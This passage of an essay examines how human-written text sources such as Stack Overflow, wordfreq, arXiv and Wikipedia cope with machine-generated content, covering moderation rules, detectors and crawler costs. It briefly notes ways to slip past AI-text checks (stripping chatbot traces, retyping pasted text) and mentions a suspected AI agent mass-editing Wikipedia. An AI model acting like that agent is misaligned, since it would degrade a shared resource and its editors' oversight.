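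The earlier decline probably had more to do with moderation. Moderators closed duplicate and off-topic questions, which kept the archive tidy but discouraged beginners from contributing. PPC Land cites research that found 49 percent of 968 posts by new users met an obstacle such as closure, no reply or an unexplained negative score.

Stack Overflow banned answers written with ChatGPT on December 5, 2022. The answers looked plausible but were often wrong, and a user could generate in seconds an answer that took an expert several minutes to check. In May 2023 the company told moderators to stop removing answers or suspending users on suspicion of AI use in most cases. It argued that moderators were wrongly accusing genuine contributors, and it worried about losing them. Many moderators, worried about the quality of the archive, went on strike on June 5. The strike ended on August 2, after the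 company agreed to rules that let moderators act again on certain signs of AI use.

The company has also sold access to the archive, announcing agreements with Google and OpenAI in 2024. Some users deleted or defaced their answers in protest because they had written them for other programmers without pay. Posts on Stack Overflow carry Creative Commons licences that let anyone reuse them with credit and under the same terms. PPC Land argues that this gives the company much less bargaining power than Reddit, which has sold access to its users' posts. In 2024 the company moved its regular data files behind a login and asked people who download them to agree not to train language models on them. A licence to copy text is of limited use if the owner makes the full collection hard to obtain, so a curator would do well to keep an independent copy.

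The archive has roughly 24 million questions and 36 million answers. At the July 2026 rate, a year of new questions would add less than 0.1 percent to it. The site is still open, but it has almost stopped being a source of current human writing about programming.

### A dataset that lost its sources

Wordfreq, the word-frequency library that Robyn Speer stopped updating in 2024, did not rely on a community of contributors. It drew on other people's text from social media, Wikipedia, news, books and the web in more than 40 languages, according to Research Live's *Language research project ceases as generative AI has ‘polluted the data’*. The final version covers language up to 2021 and is still available.

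Speer explained in *Why wordfreq will not be updated*, "I don't think anyone has reliable information about post-2021 language usage by humans." ChatGPT, for example, used "delve" so often that it raised the word's overall frequency. A small share of synthetic text can badly distort such counts. Suppose people use a word once per million words and a model uses it 30 times per million. If the model wrote 10 percent of the sample, the measured frequency would be 3.9 per million (0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × 30), almost four times the human rate.

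Speer also stopped updating wordfreq because Twitter and Reddit had ended the cheap access to posts that it relied on, and because people had become hostile to anyone who collected text, assuming it was for training AI. Even a perfect detector of AI-generated text would therefore not have been enough to keep the dataset going. An open licence doesn't solve this either, since anyone who took over wordfreq would need the same missing sources. A corpus that collects text directly from its writers would depend less on other companies' decisions, but would have to persuade those writers to contribute.

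### How Project Gutenberg uses volunteers

Project Gutenberg has published free ebooks since 1971. Many of them come from Distributed Proofreaders, a site Charles Franks founded in 2000, where volunteers have since produced more than 40,000 books. Non-profit foundations run both projects.

Distributed Proofreaders splits a scanned book into pages. A volunteer compares the image of a page with the text that software extracted from it and corrects the text. A second volunteer checks the corrected page, and usually a third does too. Other volunteers then mark up features such as italics and headings, and one person assembles the book. Anyone can join the first round, but the later rounds require experience. If each proofreader caught 80 percent of the remaining errors, a page with 25 errors would have five after the first check, one after the second and 0.2 after the third. Real proofreaders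 do somewhat worse because they tend to miss the same errors, such as "be" for "he".

Proofreading books is easier to sustain than DMOZ's directory work was. A volunteer can do one page and leave, whereas a DMOZ editor who left could hold up a whole category for months. Project managers choose which books to process, so outsiders cannot flood the site with submissions, and spammers gain nothing from correcting an old novel. A finished book needs very little upkeep, while a directory's editors have to keep checking that its links still work.

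Proofreaders can compare a text with the original page, but a curator checking whether a person wrote a new essay has no equivalent. A convincing fake might fool all three of three reviewers. Human proofreading suits the preservation of old human writing, especially where a strict corpus cannot accept a language model's repairs to bad scans, but it does not produce new writing.

### arXiv and its limit on submissions

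The arXiv server, where researchers post papers before or without peer review, has existed since 1991, mostly at Cornell University. Authors get quick publication and readers. Unpaid specialists check that each paper is suitable but do not peer-review it, so each paper takes much less time than it would at a journal.

AI has made even this light checking difficult. *Fair Moderation, Equitable Access, and AI* (Boboris, 2026) reports that arXiv received 9,869 submissions in September 2016, 20,569 in September 2024 and 40,363 in September 2026. Monthly submissions took about eight years to double, then roughly doubled again in two. The September 2026 papers produced almost 9,000 support tickets, more than one for every five submissions.

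arXiv tightened its rules several times before it limited numbers. Singh (2025) reports that from October 31, 2025 it accepted review articles and position papers in computer science only after a journal or conference had accepted them. In January 2026 it began requiring new authors to get an endorsement from an established one, where an academic email address had previously been enough, according to Gault (2026). In May it announced one-year bans for authors who submit unchecked AI output. CERN Courier (2026) reports that a ban requires "incontrovertible evidence", such as references to papers that do not exist or instructions that the model left in the text. An author who removes these signs can avoid the ban without having written the paper.

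On October 1, 2026, arXiv limited each submitter to two new papers a month and three under consideration at once. Thomas Dietterich, who chairs its editorial advisory council, told Gault that a small proportion of authors were sending in many poor papers and taking up a disproportionate share of the moderators' time. Boboris called the limit a stopgap while arXiv improves its tools and works out a better rule.

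Submissions still rose to a record 42,152 in October, 4 percent more than in September, according to Times Higher Education's *Submissions to preprint server keep rising despite author cap* (2026). The limit may still have prevented some papers, but nobody knows how many would have arrived without it. The astronomy blogger telescoper (2026) points out that a large group can get around the limit by taking turns, because it applies to the person who submits a paper and not to every author. If most of the growth comes from many people sending one or two papers each, a limit of two will hardly affect it.

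The biologist Avasthi (2026) objects that arXiv limits how much science it accepts to what its volunteers have time for. The limit would hold back scientists who use AI to get results faster, even if their papers were good, and rejected papers count towards it. The objection is fair for science as a whole, but a corpus does not need every good text, so its keepers could use such a limit with much less harm. Avasthi's post is also an example of the classification problem, since it began as complaints that Anthropic's model Claude organised into a draft, which Avasthi then revised.

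arXiv's survival does not mean that its new papers are human-written. It allows authors to use language models if they disclose significant use and take responsibility for the result. The moderators are protecting the quality of the papers and not the human origin of the wording. A curator could use arXiv's older papers on the strength of their dates, but would need other evidence for the new ones.

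### Which differences matter

The table compares the cases on the same points. Some entries, such as the gain for spammers, are judgements.

| Resource | Owner | Contributors and reward | Joining | Gain for spammers | What replaced it | Could others carry on? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yahoo Directory | Yahoo | Paid staff | Employees only | High | Search engines | No |
| DMOZ | AOL | Volunteers, unpaid | Application, usually rejected | High | Search engines | Yes, as Curlie |
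| Zeal | LookSmart | Volunteers, unpaid | Quiz | Moderate | Search engines | No |
| Knol | Google | Authors, share of advertising income | Open | High | Wikipedia and blogs | Yes, for most articles |
| Veropedia | Private company | Wikipedia editors, unpaid | Approved editors | Low | Wikipedia | Yes |
| Stack Overflow | Prosus | Volunteers, reputation points | Open | Moderate | Chatbots | Yes, from saved copies |
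| wordfreq | Its author | One maintainer | Not applicable | None | Nothing comparable | Yes, but without good new sources |
| Project Gutenberg and Distributed Proofreaders | Non-profit foundations | Volunteers, unpaid | Open | Very low | Nothing comparable | Yes |
| arXiv | Cornell for most of its history | Authors, readership; unpaid moderators | Endorsement | High | Nothing comparable | Partly, depending on each paper's licence |

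Neither pay nor difficulty of joining distinguishes the resources that lasted from those that closed. Yahoo's directory paid its staff and Knol paid its authors, yet both closed, while Distributed Proofreaders has lasted without paying anyone. An open licence helps people rescue the material after a closure, but DMOZ, Knol and Veropedia all closed despite having licences that allowed copying.

Ownership fits the outcomes better. The two lasting projects belong to institutions with a public purpose, while companies owned Stack Overflow and the five projects that closed. A company can reasonably close a service that no longer earns money or attracts readers, but a foundation may exist only to run such a service. Company ownership doesn't always lead to closure, though. IMDb, the film database that volunteers began in 1990 and Amazon bought in 1998, is still running.

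The lack of a good substitute may be just as important. People who want a particular novel or physics paper still need that text, whereas people who used directories and Stack Overflow mostly wanted an answer and could get it elsewhere. The closest substitute for a human-written corpus is synthetic training text, so demand for the corpus is likely to last longest where synthetic text is a poor replacement, such as for current usage and rare languages.

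Nine cases are too few to show which of these factors matters most. The two projects that lasted are also the only two with non-profit or university owners. If ownership had no effect on survival, the chance of this match would be 1 in 36, because there are 36 ways to pick two cases from nine. But the table compares the projects on six points, and if each had an independent 1 in 36 chance of a perfect match, at least one would match by luck about 16 percent of the time. The cases are also not a random sample, since small volunteer projects that failed early have left few records.

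How these projects worked is stronger evidence than the count. DMOZ, Stack Overflow and arXiv all had trouble because they accepted material from people who could produce it faster than volunteers could check it. Distributed Proofreaders avoided this by choosing its own material. A corpus could do the same by inviting a limited number of writers, but the collection would be smaller and less varied. Wikipedia lets almost anyone edit, so its volunteers have to find bad text after it arrives.

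## How Wikipedia keeps out spam and machine-written text

Volunteers built most of Wikipedia's defences against vandals and advertisers long before chatbots. Some are automatic programs, some direct people to suspicious edits, and some limit who may edit a page. An invented example shows how they work together. Someone opens a new account and adds a line in capital letters to the English article on kidney stones, claiming that herbal drops dissolve stones in three days and linking to a shop.

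### What happens to a crude advertisement

Wikipedia first checks for spam when someone tries to save an edit. Its software compares every newly added link with the spam blacklist, a list of web addresses that volunteers maintain, and refuses the edit if a link matches. The software checks only the links, so a spammer advertising a shop that opened last week under a new address gets past this check. The software logs the links it refuses but not the spam it misses, so the log can't be used to calculate a catch rate.

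Edit filters also work before an edit appears. Each filter is a rule, written by a volunteer, that can combine facts about the account and the text. For example, a filter could look for accounts less than four days old that add a link and write mostly in capitals. According to *Wichtige Fragen*, a researcher's notes on the system, a filter can warn the editor, refuse the edit, or take away the extra rights that accounts gain automatically after a few days. Editors can report a refusal that they think is a mistake. By the count in the notes, 155 people could manage filters on English Wikipedia. Each filter has its own error rate, so there is no single figure for the whole system.

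Suppose the spammer switches to lower case and uses a new address. The edit now goes live, and ClueBot NG, a program that has run since 2010, estimates the probability that it is vandalism. The Verge's *This machine kills trolls* describes about 300 inputs to this estimate. Some are word statistics, so a word that appears mostly in good edits lowers the probability. A neural network combines the inputs into one number. If the number is above a threshold, ClueBot NG removes the edit and warns the editor, unless one of a few exceptions applies, such as the editor being on a list of trusted users.

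ClueBot NG has the clearest published error rates of any layer. According to its own Wikipedia page, *User:ClueBot NG*, it catches about 40 percent of vandalism at a false-positive rate of 0.1 percent, and about 55 percent at a rate of 0.25 percent. If 5,000 of 100,000 edits are vandalism, the 0.1 percent setting removes 2,000 bad edits and 95 good ones, while the 0.25 percent setting removes 2,750 bad edits and about 238 good ones. The operators used to run the 0.25 percent setting but now run the 0.1 percent one, which in this example avoids about 140 wrong removals but misses 750 more bad edits. The true number of wrong removals is lower, since the published rates leave out the final exceptions.

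At the stricter setting, ClueBot NG leaves about 60 percent of vandalism for people to find. The Wikimedia Foundation, the non-profit that hosts Wikipedia, helps them by scoring edits. Its ORES system, launched in late 2015, estimated separately whether an edit was damaging and whether its author meant well, which helped patrollers tell a clumsy newcomer from a vandal. The foundation has since replaced ORES with models that learn from which past edits were reverted, or undone, and estimate the chance that a new edit will be reverted.

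Patrollers, the volunteers who watch the list of recent changes, use these scores to decide which edits to read first, but the scores don't remove anything. On Wikidata, one such classifier caught 89 percent of vandalism while cutting the patrollers' workload by 98 percent. It relied much more on who had made an edit than on the edit itself, so patrollers were more likely to check newcomers' edits.

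A patroller who opens the kidney stone edit sees the old and new versions side by side and can undo the change with a click. Warnings accumulate if the spammer tries again. The German project reframeTech followed the case of an account that typed a complaint in capitals into the middle of an article about a housing programme. ClueBot NG deleted the complaint and, because this was the account's third act of vandalism, flagged the account so that an administrator could block it.

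Spammers can open new accounts, and administrators have two main responses. They can protect the page, usually by allowing edits only from accounts that are at least four days old and have made ten edits. A stronger level requires 30 days and 500 edits. Protection works well but also prevents all honest newcomers from editing the page. Administrators can also request a CheckUser investigation, in which one of a few dozen trusted volunteers compares the internet addresses and browser details that accounts have used in roughly the past three months. This can link several accounts to one person but can miss someone who changes networks and devices.

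If the spammer writes a whole article about the drops instead, the article goes to new-page review. Wikipedia's Counter-Vandalism Unit, which trains patrollers, says these reviewers look for copyright violations, vandalism, attacks on people, hoaxes and spam. They fix small problems and nominate unsuitable pages for deletion.

### Why a false citation is harder to remove

Now suppose the spammer asks a chatbot for a neutral paragraph about herbal treatments for kidney stones. The paragraph mentions a plant extract that the drops contain, says that small trials found fewer new stones, and cites a real urology journal article that reports no such finding.

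| Layer | What it checks | Likely result for this paragraph |
|---|---|---|
| Spam blacklist | Web addresses | Passes, because the journal is legitimate |
| Edit filters | Account history and patterns in the text | Passes unless the chatbot left obvious traces |
| ClueBot NG | Word statistics and account history | Passes, because the wording resembles a good edit |
| Revert-risk score | Similarity to edits that people undid | Perhaps a raised score because the account is new |
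| Patrollers | The change itself | Passes unless somebody reads the journal article |
| New-page review | New articles | Does not apply to an existing article |
| Page protection | Age and edit count of the account | Passes if the page is unprotected |
| Blocks and CheckUser | Misconduct and linked accounts | No grounds for action yet |

A patroller can undo a paragraph with a false citation as quickly as an advertisement, but needs longer to discover that it should be removed. An advertisement is recognizable at a glance. To check the citation, the patroller has to obtain the journal article, which may be behind a paywall, and read enough of it to see that the claim isn't there.

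*Wikipedia in the age of generative AI* (2026) is by Sage Ross, chief technology officer of Wiki Education, a non-profit that helps students and other newcomers write for Wikipedia. It describes how volunteer editors used to judge strangers partly by whether they wrote coherently and seemed to know the subject. Promoters also had to work hard to imitate Wikipedia's neutral tone. Chatbots now write coherent, neutral prose for anyone, so coherence and a neutral tone are no longer very useful signs.

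Wiki Education's *Generative AI and Wikipedia editing* shows how much staff time the checking can take. The organisation ran the detector Pangram on all 3,078 articles that participants in its programmes had created since 2022, and Pangram flagged 178. About half of the staff then spent a month reviewing the flagged articles. They expected invented sources but found them in only 7 percent of these articles. More than two-thirds failed because they made plausible claims and cited real, relevant sources that did not support those claims. In most of the flagged articles, this was true of nearly every cited sentence.

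Volunteers can't check everything, because a chatbot can write an article in a minute and checking it takes far longer. If an article has 20 citations and each takes roughly five minutes to check, the article takes 100 minutes. If only a third of such articles pass, volunteers spend 300 minutes for each article they can keep, before correcting any errors. Wiki Education concluded that its staff would have spent far less time researching and writing the articles themselves than checking them.

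Software may eventually make checking sources less work. *維基百科志工清理AI文章，偵測後仍要逐項查來源* (林, 2026) reports that a volunteer has built an AI tool that compares claims with their sources, but that it still makes mistakes. The article draws on an interview that Ellia Lebleu gave to IEEE Spectrum in October 2026. Lebleu co-founded WikiProject AI Cleanup, a group of volunteers who have looked for machine-written text since 2023. One of the group's examples is a passage about the beetle *Estola albosignata* that cited real but irrelevant documents in German and French. The French one was about a different creature.

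### Rules that shift the work

Wikipedia's essay on large language models describes an informal "social contract" under which editors put enough effort into their contributions that others don't have to clean up after them. Chatbots make it easy to break this contract. Since August 2025, English Wikipedia's editors have adopted several rules that reduce the work of removing machine-written text or shift the work back to the people who want to keep the text.

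The first was G15, a new ground for speedy deletion adopted in August 2025. Deleting an article normally requires a week-long discussion, as heise online explains in *Wikipedia responds to AI flood with new rapid deletion policy*. Under G15, an administrator can delete a machine-written article at once if it shows clear signs that nobody reviewed it. Slashdot's *Wikipedia Editors Adopt 'Speedy Deletion' Policy for AI Slop Articles* lists two kinds of sign. One is a phrase that a chatbot addressed to its user, such as "Here is your Wikipedia article on". The other is a citation to a paper that doesn't exist or has nothing to do with the subject, such as beetle research in an article on computer science. In 404 Media's report on the decision, an editor argued that Wikipedia needed to be able to delete bogus text as quickly as people could generate it.

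G15 applies only to the most careless cases. A high detector score is not enough, 林 notes, and the rule covers whole pages, so it would not apply to the kidney stone paragraph. On November 24, 2025, editors adopted a broader but very short guideline against using language models to generate new articles from scratch, which Willison (2025) quotes in full. It did not cover additions to existing articles. In early 2026, *WikiProject AI Cleanup/Policies* still described G15 as the most important AI rule.

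In early March 2026, a suspected AI agent called TomWikiAssist wrote several articles and edited others. Lebleu, who was already proposing a stricter rule, said that an agent can work around the clock and do much more damage than a person with a chatbot (Adair, 2026, *Wikipedia editors adopt stronger rules against AI-generated content*). Editors accepted the proposal on March 20, according to 404 Media's *Wikipedia Bans AI-Generated Content*. The new rule prohibits using language models to generate or rewrite article content, with two exceptions.

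Quartz's *Wikipedia editors ban AI generated articles* gives the result of the vote as 40 to 2, which is consistent with Adair's report that more than 40 editors took part in the discussion. A few dozen people thus made a rule for a site that tens of thousands edit. Wikipedia's editors don't decide such questions by counting votes alone, since whoever closes a discussion is supposed to weigh the arguments.

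The first exception lets editors use a model to help with their own writing. In a March 22 copy of Wikipedia's guideline on writing articles with large language models, editors could ask a model for "refinements" and accept some of them after review, provided that the model added no content. By March 27, when Boing Boing's *Wikipedia bans AI-generated content* (2026) quoted the guideline, the wording had changed to "basic copyedits". The change matters for a corpus because refinements could include rewording whole sentences, while basic copyedits suggests changes closer to spelling corrections.

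The second exception lets editors use a model to translate articles from other language editions if they know the original language well enough to check the result. English Wikipedia would therefore still receive machine translations even if everyone obeyed the ban, and a curator with strict rules would have to leave them out. Editors are supposed to note translations in the page history, so a curator can use it to find them, but not reliably.

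Wikipedia also has a guideline on presumptive removal of AI-generated content, which deals with people who have already added a lot of machine-written text. Once editors have established that someone has a history of AI use, they can assume that a series of that person's edits breaks the rules if the edits match, in timing and pattern, others that were very likely AI-generated. Editors can then revert changes to existing pages without reviewing them. They can also nominate for deletion any page on which the person was the only significant contributor. An administrator deletes the page if nobody objects within five days and the nomination meets the requirements.

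Presumptive removal shifts the burden of checking to whoever wants to keep the text. Anyone may restore it, but they have to review the content and its sources first and take responsibility for them. If the kidney stone spammer had made 40 such edits, volunteers would need to investigate only enough of them to establish the pattern. They could then remove the rest without looking at each one, and would probably lose some good text.

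Under these rules, a passage can meet Wikipedia's standards without being human-written. Anyone who restores a removed paragraph has to make it accurate and correct its tone, but some of the model's sentences may remain. Wiki Education similarly let flagged text return to Wikipedia if an instructor could find its facts in the cited sources. This is reasonable for an encyclopedia, whose readers mainly need correct information.

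### Filters and warnings for chatbot text

English Wikipedia has had an edit filter for possible AI-generated text since December 5, 2025, and another for possible AI-sourced citations since September 16, 2026. A filter can search for traces that people forget to remove, such as a stock phrase from a chatbot or a web address ending in a tracking code that names ChatGPT. These traces are strong evidence, but anyone who knows about them can delete them.

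The Wikimedia Foundation has also added LLM Paste Check, which warns editors when they paste text that may have come from a chatbot. Text copied from a chatbot's website often contains hidden formatting data. When the tool finds this data, it marks the pasted text as possibly AI-generated and prompts the editor to choose whether to keep or remove it. The foundation turned it on by default for English Wikipedia on September 24, 2026, and for all other editions on October 8.

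The developers expected the check to miss a lot, because chatbot companies keep changing the hidden data. In *Introduce an LLM-specific version of Paste Check*, a page on the foundation's public software tracker, a volunteer reports that an early version recognised text from Google's Gemini however the user copied it, but recognised text from Anthropic's Claude only if the user selected it by hand instead of pressing the copy button. Another tester found that pasting from the clipboard on a phone didn't trigger the check. Retyping the text or passing it through a plain text editor would presumably avoid the check too.

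A trial of an earlier version suggests how people respond to such warnings. The original Paste Check, meant to prevent copyright violations, asks editors whether they wrote the text they pasted. *Run an A/B test to evaluate impact of Paste Check* reports the foundation's trial on 22 Wikipedias in October and November 2025. Editors reverted 8.6 percent of edits that had shown the warning, compared with 10.5 percent of similar edits without it, but the difference may be due to chance. On mobile phones, the revert rate was higher with the warning, though the sample was small. In 56 percent of the edits with a warning, people chose to keep what they had pasted.

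A warning can therefore help people who don't know the rule, but it won't stop those who intend to break it. It may be more useful for alerting patrollers, as the developers partly intended, because knowing that a paragraph came from a chatbot gives them a reason to check its sources.

### How much machine-written text reaches Wikipedia

*The Rise of AI-Generated Content in Wikipedia*, by Brooks, Eggert and Peskoff, made the first widely cited estimate of the share of new Wikipedia articles that are AI-generated. They ran two detectors, GPTZero and Binoculars, on about 3,000 English articles created in August 2024, after setting both to flag no more than 1 percent of older articles. They counted about 5 percent of the new articles as AI-generated and call this a lower bound. Correcting for both misses and false alarms, using Binoculars' sensitivity of about 72 percent on the RAID benchmark,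 gives (0.05 − 0.01) / (0.72 − 0.01), or about 5.6 percent, so the two errors nearly cancel out.

Later figures are much higher, but they are not directly comparable with the 5 percent because they include drafts, many of which never become articles. According to the IEEE Spectrum interview with Lebleu, the share was about 20 percent of new articles and drafts at the end of 2025 and 15 to 16 percent in early 2026. The drop came soon after the November guideline and the December filter, which may have discouraged some people. People may also have disguised their text better, or newer models may have been harder to detect.

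Even 20 percent of new articles is a small share of the whole encyclopedia. English Wikipedia has about seven million articles and gains about 180,000 a year. If a fifth of those were machine-written and all of them survived, they would add about half a percentage point a year to the synthetic share. But the share among new articles matters more to a curator adding to the August 2022 dump. The estimates also leave out machine-written paragraphs that people add to old articles. *TSM-Bench*, by Quaremba and colleagues, shows that detectors are much worse at identifying these.

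Wiki Education has more detailed records because it can follow its own participants, who make up about 19 percent of all new active editors on English Wikipedia. In the second half of 2025, it used Pangram to check their edits in near real time, including edits in sandboxes (private practice pages). Pangram raised 1,406 alerts, only 314 of them for live articles. The participants received automatic emails explaining the problem, and some removed the flagged text.

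Based on the earlier trend, the staff had expected about 25 percent of participants to add AI-generated text to articles, but 5 percent did. Only 3 percent of the 6,357 new editors the organisation supported that autumn had more than one alert of any kind. These results are encouraging, but there was no control group, and the forecast of 25 percent may have been too high. Unlike most new Wikipedia editors, these newcomers also had instructors, training and paid staff to remove bad edits.

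Pangram's false alarms were mostly in bibliographies and outlines, which mix prose with lists and fragments. Pangram also correctly flagged some AI-generated text that someone outside the programme had added to an article before students copied a section into a sandbox to improve it. Pangram's developer supplied the service for free, so Wiki Education isn't an entirely independent judge of it. But researchers who tested Pangram on the students' edits from between 2015 and the release of ChatGPT, leaving out the dates, reported that it flagged none of them.

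### What still gets through

Machine-written text can also enter Wikipedia through the sources it cites. *IA et faux médias* (Truong, 2026) describes a partnership between Wikimedia France, a charity that supports the French edition, and Next, a French news site that tracks AI-generated news sites. Next knew of 1,000 such sites in French in January 2025 and almost 20,000 by November 2026. Many look like ordinary newspapers, so even an editor who writes every word by hand may cite one without realizing it is AI-generated.

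LaLIST's *Sites d'infos générés par IA* (2026) reports that French Wikipedia had more than 30,000 references to 2,187 of these sites, or about 14 per site. In December 2026, volunteers are trying to clean up the references to 31 of the sites in 31 days. At the average rate, that would remove about 425 references, or 1.4 percent of the total, although they could remove many more by starting with the most-cited sites. The list seems reliable. When volunteers checked an earlier version, with just over 800 sites, they found none that Next had listed by mistake.

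These references make the articles less reliable, because a model may have invented the facts. They don't make the articles synthetic. A person may have written every sentence, and a corpus for studying language could use the articles safely. The partners also want to block new references to the sites. The spam blacklist is much better suited to this than to detecting AI text, because it only has to match an address.

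Translation is a larger problem for a corpus. 404 Media's *AI Translations Are Adding 'Hallucinations' to Wikipedia Articles* reports that OKA, an organisation that pays contractors to translate Wikipedia articles, told them to paste text into Gemini or ChatGPT and check the facts in the result. Editors who examined the translations found sentences with no source, sources that had changed without explanation, and paragraphs that cited unrelated material. An instruction to check the output evidently does not ensure a careful review.

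Small editions have fewer people to notice such errors, and often few readers to report them. MIT Technology Review reported in September 2025 that volunteers on four African-language editions estimated that 40 to 60 percent of articles were uncorrected machine translations. These estimates are informal, but far above any figure for English. The Greenlandic edition was in such poor condition that its main administrator asked for it to be closed. In some small languages, Wikipedia is one of the largest sources of text online.

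The English ban doesn't apply to these editions, since each makes its own rules. Spanish Wikipedia already prohibits using language models to create or expand articles, according to Tech Newsday's *Wikipedia bans AI-generated content in articles, allows limited editing use*. But a small edition may have nobody to write or enforce such a rule. A curator should probably treat every edition separately, and accept articles from the smallest ones only if a fluent speaker has read them.

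People also write text by hand to influence models. Wiki Education reports that chatbots pick up new Wikipedia edits quickly, so even obscure articles have become targets. Campaigners once had little reason to edit an article with three readers a day, but a sentence in it may now affect a chatbot's answers to thousands of people. If a campaigner writes the sentence without AI, no AI rule applies and no detector should flag it. The ordinary rules on neutrality and sources still apply, but volunteers have to notice the edit before they can enforce them. Any corpus that developers are known to use would attract the same kind of writing, much as DMOZ attracted people who wanted links.

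### The cost to honest editors and newcomers

Stricter enforcement leads to more false accusations. In *Forums that forbid AI content… How's it going?*, a discussion on a forum for people who run online communities, someone who has edited Wikipedia for 16 years says they were wrongly accused of adding AI-generated content to an article. Their complaints to Wikipedia's arbitration committee and the Wikimedia Foundation have not succeeded so far. This is one side of a dispute, and nobody knows how common such cases are. The March guideline tries to prevent them by warning that some people naturally write like a language model and by requiring more than stylistic evidence before administrators punish anyone.

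The ban also affects people who have something to contribute but write English poorly. A volunteer commenting on the design of the LLM Paste Check says that a fair amount of the AI use on English Wikipedia comes from such editors, and suggests directing them to the edition in their own language. They may be the best people to improve English coverage of their own countries, but redirecting them would give a human corpus original text in other languages instead of English written by a model.

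The best-known warning about strict enforcement, which predates chatbots, is *The Rise and Decline of an Open Collaboration System* (2013). Halfaker, Geiger and colleagues studied why the number of active editors on English Wikipedia had been falling since 2007. They found that well-meaning newcomers had become more likely to have their work rejected, and that those whose work was rejected were less likely to stay. They blamed this partly on automated tools, which made it easy to revert a newcomer's edit without explaining why.

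The data are observational, so other differences between the newcomers may explain part of the result. People who leave after a rejection may have been less committed from the start, and after 2007 people had many other ways to spend time online. Still, the explanation is plausible, and the AI rules could make the problem worse, for instance because presumptive removal lets editors revert somebody's work without reading it. Halfaker later led the development of ORES, a system meant to distinguish newcomers who make honest mistakes from vandals.

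Prompts that appear before an edit goes live seem to do less harm. In November and December 2025, the foundation tested one called Reference Check on English Wikipedia. It asks newcomers to add a source when they add new content without one. *Run a controlled experiment to evaluate impact of Reference Check at en.wiki* reports that the share of new-content edits that added a source and survived for 48 hours rose from 56 to 68 percent in the group that had the feature. The prompt also made some people give up. When it appeared, the share of attempted edits that people completed fell from 94.0 to 87.6 percent on computers and from 74.1 to 69.4 percent on phones.

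Whether the prompt is worthwhile depends on how many edits last. On computers, 75.5 percent of published edits lasted 48 hours without the prompt and 77.9 percent with it. Multiplying by the completion rates gives about 71 lasting edits per 100 attempts without the prompt and 68 with it. On phones, the share of published edits that lasted rose from 56.4 to 66.7 percent with the prompt, so lasting edits rose from about 42 to 46 per 100 attempts. The foundation could not rule out chance as the reason more published edits lasted, so the gain on phones is less certain than the fall in completed edits.

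The trial did not show whether the people who gave up came back later. In the Paste Check trial, 6 percent of contributors returned one to two weeks later and made an edit that lasted, whether or not they had seen the warning. This suggests that one prompt does little lasting harm, but also that Wikipedia loses most newcomers even without one.

A curator who wants recent Wikipedia text could accept it only from people who were already editing regularly before ChatGPT was released, since page histories show which account added each passage. Wiki Education considers it unlikely that long-standing daily editors would paste in a chatbot's text without checking it against its sources. They might still use a model for wording, but the curator could compare the style of their new text with that of their earlier edits. No new editors can join this group, so as its members gradually stop editing,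 the curator would need another way to decide which of their replacements to trust.

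## Who pays for human text and who may copy it

Most people whose writing is in training corpora wrote it for rewards unrelated to AI. Bloggers want readers, Wikipedia editors often want recognition from other editors, and reporters need a salary. A chatbot that has learned from their work can answer a question without sending anyone to the original page. The site then loses a visitor who might have seen an advertisement, made a donation or corrected a mistake. If enough writers give up as a result, as many on Stack Overflow already have, future models will have less new human text to learn from.

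Search engines copy pages too, but they send readers back to the sites. AI World reports that Google recently crawled about five pages for every visitor it sent to a website, while Anthropic's Claude often retrieves pages without showing users a link.

Wikipedia is a good case for checking whether losing readers leads a site to lose money and writers, because the Wikimedia Foundation publishes its traffic data and financial accounts.

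### Wikipedia's readers and editors

In October 2025 the foundation reported that people were viewing about 8 percent fewer Wikipedia pages than a year earlier. It had nearly missed the decline because it was counting some bots as people. Computing's *Wikipedia reports traffic drop, blames AI search and social media* describes a spike in traffic from Brazil in May 2025 that turned out to come from bots built to look human. The foundation then improved its bot detection and reclassified the traffic from March to August, according to Search Engine Journal's *Wikipedia Traffic Down As AI Answers Rise*.

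The 8 percent fall may be somewhat overstated. The foundation's chart shows revised figures only from spring 2025 onward, so the 2024 figures may still include views by bots that the old rules missed. If such bots made 3 percent of the "human" views in 2024, the real fall was about 5 percent. The foundation blames AI search and social media, which is plausible, but total page views can't show how much each contributed.

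404 Media's *Wikipedia Says AI Is Causing a Dangerous Decline in Human Visitors* quotes the Wikimedia Foundation's warning that fewer visits may mean fewer volunteers and donors. Neither has clearly happened yet. *Election cycles come and go, and Wikimedia Foundation achieves record revenue* (Oltrepier, Bri and Kolbe, 2025) reports record revenue for the year to June 2025, but only the last four months of that year overlap with the reported fall in readers.

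Editor numbers are harder to interpret. KQED's *Staff of San Francisco-Based Wikipedia Demand Union Recognition, Raise Concerns Over AI* (2026) gives nearly 280,000 volunteers, and the Digital Public Goods Alliance's *Wikimedia Foundation* page gives nearly 300,000. Both figures are round and undefined, so the difference between them isn't evidence of a trend. The Signpost (2026), a newspaper written by Wikipedia's volunteers, reported in June that English Wikipedia had reached a milestone in its number of highly active editors. This is mildly reassuring, but many of those editors probably joined years ago, so a shortage of recruits would take time to affect their numbers.

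### What crawlers cost and what their owners pay

Automated visits rose while human visits fell. The bandwidth Wikimedia uses for images and video grew by 50 percent from January 2024 to early 2025, mostly because of bots. Bots account for only about 35 percent of page views but at least 65 percent of the most expensive traffic, according to the Wikimedia Foundation's analysis, reprinted in The Signpost (2025). By those figures, bots generate about three and a half times as much expensive traffic per page view as people do.

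The difference comes from caching. Wikimedia can serve popular pages cheaply because it keeps copies in data centres near its readers. People mostly read those pages, but crawlers request everything, including obscure pages that have to come from the main data centres. The foundation's slides *Bot traffic at Wikimedia* report that crawlers also request pages from its bug tracker and code review system, which encyclopedia readers don't need.

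Smaller institutions have the same problem and fewer engineers to deal with it. The GLAM-E Lab, which studies open access to cultural collections, surveyed museums, libraries and archives in April 2025. Of the 43 respondents, 39 had seen a recent rise in traffic, and 27 of those 39 blamed bots collecting AI training data.

Wikipedia is openly licensed, so Wikimedia can charge for delivering it but not for permission to copy it. Its Wikimedia Enterprise service gives companies the data faster and in larger volumes than they could get by scraping web pages, according to *Wikimedia Foundation strikes deals with Amazon, Meta, Microsoft, Mistral AI, and Perplexity*. Google was already a customer when Wikimedia Enterprise's *Wikipedia 25th Anniversary Enterprise Partners Announcement* (2026) first named Amazon, Meta, Microsoft, Mistral AI, and Perplexity as customers. Their contract prices are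 secret.

According to Wikimedia Enterprise's financial report for 2024–25, the service earned $8.3 million and cost $4.4 million to run. Its revenue had grown by 148 percent in a year but was still only 4 percent of the Wikimedia Foundation's income, which implies a total income of about $208 million. The service's surplus of $3.9 million was less than 2 percent of that income.

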